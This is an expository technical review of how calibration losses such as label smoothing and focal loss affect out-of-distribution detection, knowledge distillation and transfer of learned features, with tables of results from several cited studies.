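A network trained on five skin diseases will assign one of the five to a patient with a sixth. To catch such out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, a detector gives every image a score and rejects those above a threshold. AUROC here measures how well the score ranks unknown images above known ones. Zhu and colleagues found that a score that separates unknown images well can still be poor at detecting errors on known classes.

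Detection depends on the order of the scores, so a loss can improve calibration and still make detection worse. Label smoothing did this in several tests that used the network's output as the score, though it often improved detection when the score was a distance between features. Focal loss did well in the few tests available, but they cover only two networks.

### From outputs and features to an OOD score

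Five common scores are each higher for images that look less familiar:

- one minus the confidence
- the entropy of the predicted probabilities
- the largest logit with its sign reversed
- the distance between the image's features and those of the nearest training image
- the Mahalanobis distance from the image's features to the closest class mean

Confidence and entropy usually agree, but predictions of (60%, 40%, 0%) and (60%, 20%, 20%) have the same confidence and different entropies, 0.67 and 0.95. Both scores depend only on the differences between logits, so neither measures how large the largest logit is.

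The largest logit can help detect images from unknown classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknown. During training, the feature vectors of known images grew much longer than those of unknown images. Longer features raise the logit of the true class, which lowers the cross-entropy of correctly classified images. Shorter features lower the loss on images that are hard to classify, which unknown images seem to resemble. The largest logit preserves more of this difference in length than the probabilities do, and it gave an AUROC of 93.6%, compared with 90.1% for confidence.

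The Mahalanobis distance uses the features $x$ directly:

$$\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features spread around their class means. The formula gives less weight to differences in directions where the features of known images vary a lot. It assumes that every class has the same bell-shaped spread. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the lengths of real feature vectors vary too much for this assumption to hold, and that this makes detection worse.

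No detection score is best in every setting. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 detection methods on the same test sets. It separates near unknown data, which resemble the known classes, from far unknown data. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives near AUROC, then far AUROC, for networks trained with cross-entropy.

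| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 / 90.7% | 76.0 / 85.2% |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 88.1 / 91.0% | 77.1 / 87.6% |
| Largest logit | 87.5 / 91.1% | 76.5 / 89.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 / 93.0% | 71.1 / 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7% | 55.4 / 74.3% |

The nearest-neighbour distance is the best of the five on CIFAR-10 but worse than confidence on ImageNet's near unknown data.

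Temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by largest logit or by feature distance. It can change how they rank by confidence, but the gains in the table are at most 2.4 points. A calibration loss changes the weights, so it can affect every score. For example, label smoothing limits the logits of known images, which may reduce the gap between them and the logits of unknown images. It also pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster, which may make unknown images easier to detect by distance.

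### Smoothing on Wide ResNets

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 40-layer Wide ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing. They measured accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC against five sets of unknown images:

- MNIST digits
- Fashion-MNIST clothing
- LSUN scenes
- Tiny-ImageNet
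- SVHN, or CIFAR-10 for the network trained on SVHN

On each training set, ECE first fell and then rose as smoothing increased. Accuracy was higher at the lowest ECE than without smoothing. AUROC, however, fell with each increase in smoothing tested. For the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10, it fell steeply beyond the amount that gave the lowest ECE. Someone who tuned smoothing for ECE would therefore have made detection worse without noticing.

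In Lee and Cheon's networks, moderate label smoothing improved both accuracy and calibration but made detection worse. This also counts against Vaze and colleagues' argument that a classifier with lower test error should be better calibrated, and that its low confidence should then indicate a new class. Calibration on known classes constrains confidence only on images from those classes.

### Known images trained like unknown ones

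Lee and Cheon explain the harm by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that fine-tunes a network on sample images from outside its classes. Outlier exposure adds a term that pulls the predictions for these images towards the uniform distribution $u$. Writing $\text{CE}$ for cross-entropy and $y$ for the one-hot label, the full loss is

$$\text{CE}(y, p_{\text{known}}) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(u, p_{\text{unknown}})$$

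Label smoothing applies the same pull towards $u$ to the model's outputs on known images. This moves them closer to the output that a detector needs for unknown images, and more smoothing strengthens the pull.

The comparison with outlier exposure correctly describes the direction in which label smoothing pulls confidence, but it doesn't explain why AUROC falls. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of 91% on a known image, whereas outlier exposure trains the network towards 10% on an unknown one. Suppose a network's confidence drops from 99.9% to 91% on known images and stays at 60% on unknown images. Confidence still separates the two groups perfectly, so AUROC remains 100%. For AUROC to fall, some unknown images must receive higher confidence than some known ones, and the comparison gives no reason why they would.

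To support their account, Lee and Cheon fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 teacher network by outlier exposure with Tiny-ImageNet. They then trained student networks only on CIFAR-10 images, labelled with the teacher's probabilities.

| Unknown images | Teacher | Wide ResNet student | DenseNet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| SVHN | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |

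The students detected unknown images about as well as the teacher, or better, even though they were trained without any unknown images. This is good evidence that soft labels on known images can affect how a model responds to unknown ones. It doesn't show that the pull towards uniformity causes the harm from smoothing, because the harm could also come from missing information about which classes an image resembles. The teacher's labels contain this information, while smoothed labels give every wrong class the same value.

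Another possible cause is the mechanism Xia and colleagues found for errors on known classes, in which smoothing lowers the top logit most when the prediction is most likely to be right. If smoothing affects unknown images the way it affects known images with doubtful predictions, it would lower their top logits less, and some could end up with higher top logits than known images. Lee and Cheon did not compare logits, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

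### Focal loss and the 35-point swing

Mukhoti and colleagues tested detection with two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the entropy of the prediction as the score. The first two columns use SVHN as the unknown data. The other two use CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C. All values are AUROC before temperature scaling.

| Loss | SVHN, ResNet-110 | SVHN, Wide ResNet | Noise, ResNet-110 | Noise, Wide ResNet |
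|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Label smoothing (ε = 0.05) | 68.7% | 84.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Maximum mean calibration error | 85.3% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Brier score as the loss | 94.8% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Focal loss (γ = 3) | 96.7% | 98.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Focal loss, schedule | 90.8% | 98.3% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

On SVHN, focal loss with an exponent of 3 beats cross-entropy by 35 points with one network and by 1.4 points with the other. Nearly all of the difference between these margins comes from cross-entropy, whose score differs by 35 points between the two networks even though their test errors on CIFAR-10 are close, at 4.9% and 3.9%.

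The low baseline of 61.7% may be a chance result. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 reached 90.7% with confidence as the score, averaged over four far sets that include SVHN. The standard deviation over three runs was only 0.4 points. The network and score are different, but 61.7% still looks unusual by comparison. The two versions of focal loss also differ by 6 points on the ResNet-110, although they are nearly the same loss. Mukhoti and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, so the 35-point gain is a poor estimate of how much focal loss would help another network.

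On the ResNet-110, temperature scaling slightly lowered the cross-entropy model's score, to 59.7%, so it did not close the gap with focal loss. Focal loss must have changed more than the overall size of that network's logits. On the Wide ResNet, scaling raised the cross-entropy model's score to 97.6%, only 0.4 points below focal loss.

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 12 points on the Wide ResNet, which agrees with Lee and Cheon's results. It raised AUROC by 7 points on the ResNet-110, which contradicts their explanation, but the baseline is doubtful, so this is a weak counterexample. Focal loss also lowers confidence on known images but did not harm detection here, so lower confidence alone is not enough to make detection worse.

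### Noisy images are not unknown classes

Mukhoti and colleagues count the noisy CIFAR-10 images as OOD, although these images still belong to the known classes. Their test measures how well entropy separates noisy images from clean ones, not how well the network is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated network could have an AUROC of about 50% if it classified both kinds of image equally well and with the same confidence. The AUROC could also be high for a badly underconfident network, such as one that was right on 60% of the noisy images but gave them only 30% confidence.

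Unlike Mukhoti and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues count blurred or restyled images of known classes as known, so the detector should accept them while rejecting new classes. All the methods they tested performed much worse on this task, which they call full-spectrum detection, than on ordinary detection. A loss that raises entropy on every noisy image would do well in the test by Mukhoti and colleagues but could do badly in this one.

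The noise results are still evidence about whether confidence responds to shift. On both networks, entropy separated noisy from clean images better with focal loss than with cross-entropy, by 1 to 8 points depending on the version. Label smoothing made the separation worse, by 5 points on one network and 10 on the other. The test does not compare the change in confidence with the fall in accuracy, so it can't show whether confidence changed by the right amount.

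### New classes from the same collection

Open-set recognition is harder than telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 objects because the known and unknown classes usually come from the same dataset. Vaze and colleagues used label smoothing as one of several ways to train a more accurate classifier, which they expected to be better at detecting unknown classes. Across standard datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

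In one experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, networks were trained on 20 classes, and the other 180 were treated as unknown. Adding label smoothing, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, raised accuracy from 82.5% to 84.2% and AUROC from 78.4% to 83.0%, using the largest logit as the score. The smoothed network still reached an AUROC of 82.7% with confidence as the score, so the choice of score doesn't explain the gain.

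They report an extremely strong smoothing amount of 0.9. By the usual formula, this sets the target for the true class at 14.5% and for each wrong class at 4.5%. A network that meets these targets is grossly underconfident, yet its scores ranked unknown images better. The probabilities would be useless as they stand, but detection uses only their order.

This is the opposite of what Lee and Cheon found. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the difference, since smoothing also raised accuracy in Lee and Cheon's networks. The studies also differ in architecture, training data and how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, and no experiment varies these one at a time. On the other standard datasets, Vaze and colleagues left smoothing out because validation accuracy was best without it, so those results don't show how smoothing would have affected detection.

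### Distances between features

Tight clusters should help a detector that measures distance. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with a score that they compute in three steps:

1. At several layers, measure the distance from the image's features to those of the nearest training image.
2. Divide each distance by its average for known images, so that the layers are comparable.
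3. Average the results over the layers.

Suppose a known image is 2 units from its nearest training image, and an unknown image is 3 units from its nearest. If smoothing shrinks these distances to 1 and 2, the ratio of the unknown image's distance to the known image's rises from 1.5 to 2. Bahri and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the shape of the data, this ratio grows whenever features of known images contract faster than those of unknown images. The proof assumes the faster contraction, so only experiments can show whether it holds.

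They used small networks and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Smoothing raised AUROC in 17 of 21 combinations of known and unknown data, excluding tests in which the "unknown" images were flipped copies of known ones. The table gives five of these combinations, with ordinary confidence for comparison.

| Known → unknown | Confidence | Distance, no smoothing | Distance, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 69.7% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
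| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 72.2% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 63.3% | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 72.5% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 → Omniglot characters | 35.6% | 98.0% | 96.0% |

When the network was trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, distance was the worse score without smoothing and the better one with it. When the datasets were swapped, distance did worse than guessing with or without smoothing, because the house numbers lay closer to the training images than CIFAR-10's own test images did. In the Omniglot row, confidence failed instead, as the network was more confident on handwritten characters than on the photographs it was trained to classify. AUROC rose with the amount of smoothing up to a point that varied between datasets, then fell.

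*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a single point, hurts out-of-distribution detection. If a network also maps unknown images into the resulting compact clusters, their distance from the clusters no longer distinguishes them from images of known classes.

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of smoothing on features from its effect on logits. They train the features with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and spreads images apart overall. They then freeze the features and train the final layer with plain cross-entropy, so smoothing can affect only the features. The known and unknown classes are types of bird, aircraft or car, and the hard unknown classes share more visible traits with a known class. The table gives AUROC with confidence as the score,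 averaged over three runs.

| Classes | Easy, no smoothing | Easy, smoothing | Hard, no smoothing | Hard, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 76.7% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Aircraft | 77.1% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| Cars | 86.4% | 88.5% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Label smoothing improved detection by 2 to 3 points on easy unknown classes. On hard ones it helped only with birds, and the changes for aircraft and cars were smaller than the variation between runs. Features trained with smoothing can therefore make confidence better at detecting unknown classes when the final layer is trained without it. Bahavan and colleagues did not test a final layer trained with smoothing, so they don't show that smoothing this layer causes the worse detection seen elsewhere.

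Smoothing may also work differently in a contrastive loss. Bahavan and colleagues show that it then weakens the pull of each image towards its own class, whereas smoothed cross-entropy produces tighter clusters. Their method smooths images that clearly belong to their class more than those that resemble another class, so that ambiguous images are still pulled strongly towards their own class. Compared with fixed smoothing in the same contrastive loss, it changed AUROC by between −0.4 and +1.8 points when confidence was the score. Qin and colleagues did nearly the reverse to improve calibration on corrupted images, applying the most smoothing to the images closest to a class boundary.

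### Accurate networks with narrow logits

The main *OpenOOD v1.5* comparison doesn't include label smoothing or focal loss. The most similar training method it includes is LogitNorm, which divides the logits by the length of the logit vector during training, so the network can't lower its loss just by enlarging them. Compared with using the confidence of a cross-entropy network, LogitNorm raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 92.3% for near data (new classes that resemble the known ones) and from 90.7% to 96.7% for far data (clearly different images). On ImageNet, it raised far AUROC from 85.2% to 91.5% but lowered near AUROC from 76.0% to 74.6%. Limiting the size of the logits can therefore improve detection of far data without improving detection of near data.

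In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes, and tested them on eight datasets of unknown classes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network, and declined slightly above that. The strong correlation Vaze and colleagues found therefore does not extend to networks with modern training recipes.

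Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to heavy regularisation, such as training on blends of images. This regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which makes known and unknown images overlap more. Label smoothing could do the same, but the training recipes combine several techniques, so the averages do not isolate its effect. Detectors that rely on the network's output or on particular activation patterns declined the most, while those based on the geometry or statistics of the features were more stable. Developers usually design and tune detectors on networks trained with plain cross-entropy, so anyone who switches to a calibration loss needs to retest the detector on the new network.

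## Teaching smaller networks and transferring features

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it when the larger network is too slow or too expensive to run. Training the teacher with a calibration loss changes its probabilities and therefore what the student learns. Label smoothing has produced worse students in some experiments and better ones in others, and much of the difference depends on the distillation temperature and the size of the student.

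### What the wrong classes teach

Writing $\text{CE}$ for cross-entropy, the usual distillation loss is

$$L = (1-\beta)\,\text{CE}(y, p) + \beta T^2\,\text{CE}\bigl(p^{\text{teacher}}_T,\; p_T\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the one-hot label and $p$ is the student's prediction. The subscript $T$ marks probabilities computed at temperature $T$, which is the same for both networks. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures, and $\beta$ sets the teacher's weight relative to the label. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

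*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) explains the temperature with an example from Geoffrey Hinton's original work on distillation. A teacher might give a handwritten 2 a $10^{-6}$ probability of being a 3 and a $10^{-9}$ probability of being a 7. These probabilities show that the digit looks more like a 3 than a 7, but they are so small that they hardly affect the loss. At a temperature of $T = 4$ they become about 3% and 0.5%, which are large enough for the student to learn from.

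Smoothing can remove this information, as two invented photographs of cats show. Each cell gives the teacher's probabilities for cat, dog and fox.

| Photograph | Teacher without smoothing | Teacher with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cat that looks like a dog | 90 / 9 / 1% | 90 / 5 / 5% |
| Cat that looks like a fox | 90 / 1 / 9% | 90 / 5 / 5% |

Both teachers are 90% confident, so they are equally well calibrated. But the smoothed teacher gives the student the same target for both cats, and the student could get that target from label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, without a teacher. A higher temperature doesn't help, because the smoothed teacher's targets for the two cats stay identical. At $T = 2$, its probabilities become 68%, 16% and 16% for both cats, while the first teacher's become 70%, 22% and 7% for the dog-like cat.

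### More accurate teachers, worse students

Müller and colleagues noticed the problem while trying to reproduce an older result on the MNIST digits. Their teacher networks had two layers of 1,200 units, and their student networks had two layers of 800.

| Teacher trained with | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | 0.59% | 0.91% |

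The smoothed teacher was more accurate, but its student made 91 errors on the 10,000 test digits, compared with 74 for the unsmoothed teacher's student. The smoothed teacher was also trained without dropout, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

A second experiment, which isolated the effect of smoothing better, used 56-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with smoothing amounts from 0 to 0.75 to teach AlexNet, an older and shallower network. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. Smoothing made the teachers more accurate up to an amount of 0.6. Students of the unsmoothed teacher outperformed an AlexNet trained alone with label smoothing at all seven temperatures tested, from 1 to 16. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than that AlexNet and sometimes did worse. This is what we would expect from the cat example, since a smoothed teacher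 passes on little more than smoothed labels.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information about individual images remained in the logits:

1. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the training set.
2. They ran randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image through the network and recorded the difference between the airplane logit and the dog logit.
3. They estimated how much this difference reveals about which of the 600 images went in.

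The estimate, called mutual information, would be $\ln 600 = 6.4$ if the logit difference identified every image, and $\ln 2 = 0.69$ if all airplanes gave one value and all dogs another. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then declined, especially with label smoothing, to slightly above $\ln 2$. By then the logit difference contained little information about an image beyond its label. The estimate covers only one pair of classes and assumes that the logit differences are normally distributed.

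### Cases where smoothing does no harm

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues agree that smoothing erases differences between images of the same class. They argue that most of the lost information, such as how much a particular poodle resembles a fish, is of little use. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, smoothing moves the centres of their clusters further apart, which should make the classes easier to learn.

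They distilled every student from a ResNet-50 at $T = 1$, without the one-hot labels, and averaged three runs. Each cell gives accuracy first without and then with label smoothing in the teacher's training.

| Dataset and student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 76.1 → 76.1% | 71.4 → 71.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 76.1% | 76.3 → 77.1% |
| CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 79.9 → 81.5% | 77.1 → 78.4% |
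| CUB birds, ResNet-50 | 79.9 → 81.5% | 80.9 → 82.4% |

The ImageNet rows are stronger evidence than the bird photographs because the two ImageNet teachers were about equally accurate. On the bird photographs, the teacher trained with label smoothing was 1.6 points more accurate, which could explain why its students were better. Label smoothing in the teacher also did no harm in German–English translation, or when the student's weights and activations could only be −1 or +1 before scaling.

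Shen and colleagues measured the erased information by computing how much the predicted probabilities vary among images of the same class. Label smoothing lowered this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311 in a ResNet-50. However, variation in the probability of the true class can dominate the measure, so a small drop is weak evidence of how much information was erased from the probabilities of the wrong classes.

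### The role of temperature

Chandrasegaran and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results. A smoothed teacher still gives similar classes slightly more probability than dissimilar ones. Raising the temperature moves the probability of "miniature poodle" closer to that of "standard poodle", so the student learns features for standard poodles that are closer to those of miniature poodles. This undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues had found. Chandrasegaran and colleagues call the effect systematic diffusion and checked it for ten ImageNet classes by comparing students taught at $T = 1$ and $T = 3$. On training images, the centre of each class moved closer to four similar classes, relative to its distance from twenty dissimilar ones.

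The table gives student accuracy without and with smoothing of the ResNet-50 teacher, averaged over three runs for the ResNet students.

| Dataset and student | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 / 71.6% | 71.3 / 68.4% | 69.6 / 66.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 77.0% | 76.2 / 76.1% | 75.4 / 75.8% |
| CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 80.2 / 80.9% | 80.8 / 80.4% | 80.8 / 78.2% |
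| CUB birds, ResNet-50 | 82.9 / 83.7% | 82.5 / 83.4% | 82.1 / 82.1% |
| CUB birds, MobileNet-V2 | 81.1 / 81.7% | 81.9 / 80.6% | 81.3 / 79.0% |

At $T = 1$, every student of a smoothed teacher was at least as accurate as the same student taught by an unsmoothed teacher, so Chandrasegaran and colleagues advise using a smoothed teacher with a temperature of 1. At $T = 2$ and $T = 3$, smoothing the teacher hurt the three smaller students, but it made almost no difference, or helped, when the student was as large as the teacher.

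A simple calculation suggests another reason for this pattern. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the logit gap that minimizes the label-smoothing loss is 9.1. A teacher with this gap gives the true class 90% at $T = 1$ but only 9% at $T = 2$, because the small probabilities of 999 wrong classes add up. A cross-entropy teacher with a gap of 15 would still give it 64% at $T = 2$. A student that could copy the teacher's logits exactly would learn the same logits at any temperature, but a smaller student can't copy them exactly, and at $T = 2$ most of its loss comes from wrong classes that the smoothed teacher barely distinguishes.

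Temperature explains only part of what Müller and colleagues found. Their MNIST students matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature, so that result is consistent with the explanation. But on CIFAR-10 they used $T = 1$ for the smoothed teachers and still got poor students. Those teachers had smoothing of at least 0.15, compared with 0.1 in the later studies, and CIFAR-10 has few classes as similar as two breeds of poodle. Either difference could matter, but neither later study tested either one.

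### Do better-calibrated teachers make better students?

Other work finds that good calibration in the teacher helps the student. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration* that very large teachers often produce disappointing students because the teachers are poorly calibrated. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of student on CIFAR-100 using 17 teachers. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy for one kind of student and 90% for the other, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%.

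The teachers also differed in architecture, so the correlation alone doesn't show that calibration was the cause. Kim, Park and colleagues therefore changed only the calibration. They divided both networks' logits by a temperature of 4, then divided the teacher's by a further 1.5. Student accuracy rose in ten of eleven teacher-student pairings on CIFAR-100, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points. The students' expected calibration error (ECE) on source data also fell, from 16.9% to 8.7% in one pairing and from 11.1% to 3.6% in another.

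Calibration may not be the whole reason. The measure used in the correlation covers the probabilities of all classes, and in the first of these pairings the extra temperature worsened the teacher's score on it from 0.081 to 0.131, yet the student improved. Kim, Park and colleagues found that a somewhat underconfident teacher works well, and suggest that its underconfidence balances the complete certainty of the one-hot labels in the loss.

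These results are compatible with harm from label smoothing. ECE uses only the predicted class's probability, whereas a student learns from the probabilities of all classes. Temperature scaling lowers a teacher's confidence but keeps the relative sizes of its logit gaps, so a picture of a dog-like cat still gets a higher probability for dog than for fox. Label smoothing lowers confidence but also makes the probabilities of the wrong classes more similar. *Dice Semimetric Losses* (2023) hypothesizes that a teacher trained with label smoothing needs a lower distillation temperature to stay calibrated, which agrees with the advice to use $T = 1$.

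### Teachers trained with other calibration losses

Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*, blame the harm on label smoothing's fixed strength. They recommend teachers trained with losses that adapt to the data, either AdaFocal, the adaptive version of focal loss, or MDCA, which penalizes the difference between a class's average predicted probability and its frequency in a batch. Their comparison also includes the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) penalty, but they do not recommend it for teachers.

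On CIFAR-100, their best small wide residual network had an ECE of 0.98% after distillation, compared with 11.16% when trained directly with cross-entropy and 7.61% with AdaFocal. They also prove that calibrated teachers produce calibrated students, but only for linear networks with two classes. The proof also uses a weak condition for calibration, which is that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of positive examples. A model that is overconfident on half the images and equally underconfident on the other half can satisfy it.

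Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used focal loss to train a teacher in *Trust the uncertain teacher*. They fine-tuned BERT with cross-entropy, a focal term with an exponent of 10, and a reward for entropy. The reward is largest on examples the model finds hard, so easy examples can keep sharp predictions. This teacher was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one, but it raised the mean accuracy of a four-layer student on five text classification tasks from 88.2% to 92.2%, with most of the gain on tasks with many classes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the focal term from that of the entropy reward.

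They report ECE only for wrong predictions. Accuracy is then zero in every bin, so ECE equals the average confidence of the errors, and any method that lowers confidence everywhere would improve it. The better evidence is that their full method, which also corrects some of the teacher's mistakes, ranked correct predictions above errors with an AUROC of 92%, compared with 83% for ordinary distillation.

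### The student's calibration, and what happens under shift

A student can be well calibrated even if its teacher is not. Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, achieved this with data augmentation and reported that the method was also robust on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that distilling on blends of two images partly corrected for a teacher's overconfidence, while students of well-calibrated teachers closely matched their teachers.

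A student's calibration also depends on how much of the teacher's output it is trained on. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained on the teacher's full distribution were calibrated, but students trained only on its top choice were not. If the teacher gives its top word a probability of 60%, a student trained only on that choice learns to treat the word as certain.

There is less evidence on shifted data. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 30 methods under changes in style, such as from photographs to cartoons, and in misleading cues, such as the colour of a digit. The benefit of the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes shrank sharply under shift. Losing that information through smoothing may therefore do less harm there, though this is an inference. Kim, Kim and colleagues claim better calibration under shift, but their tests outside the training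 domain measure how well unknown classes are detected, and they list real-world shift as future work. For language-model agents, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of whether a student's predicted chance of success stays calibrated on its own sequences of actions.

### Features for new tasks

A student needs a teacher's probabilities, but a network can also pass on its features. Developers often keep the features of a network trained on ImageNet fixed and train only a new linear classifier for another task. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested nine losses this way, training eight ResNet-50 networks with each. To describe the features, they defined class separation as

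$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

$R^2$ is one minus the ratio of two averages: the average distance between the features of two images of the same class, divided by the average distance between the features of any two images. Distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. If the averages are 0.26 and 0.40, $R^2$ is $1 - 0.26/0.40 = 0.35$. It reaches 1 when the features of all images in each class point in the same direction.

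The last three columns give accuracy on new tasks with fixed features.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | CIFAR-100 | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 75.2% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on squared logits | 77.7% | 0.60 | 72.3% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 71.3% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
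| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 56.3% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Label smoothing improved accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by 5.5 points on car models. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on new tasks was −0.93. The explanation is that grouping each class's features tightly helps with classes the network was trained on but discards details needed to tell new classes apart. The pet breeds are an exception to the pattern but fit this explanation, because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Focal loss and MMCE were not among the nine losses, so their effect on transfer remains open.

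A test with a single loss strengthens the evidence linking greater class separation to poorer transfer. Cosine softmax computes logits from the angle between the features and each class's weights, then divides them by a temperature during training. Raising that temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but raised class separation from 0.56 to 0.77. Transfer accuracy at identifying car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

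The harm disappears when developers retrain the whole network on the new task. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 86.2% after pretraining with cross-entropy and 86.3% after pretraining with label smoothing. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses produce similar features in all but the last few blocks of the network, and those blocks change substantially during retraining.
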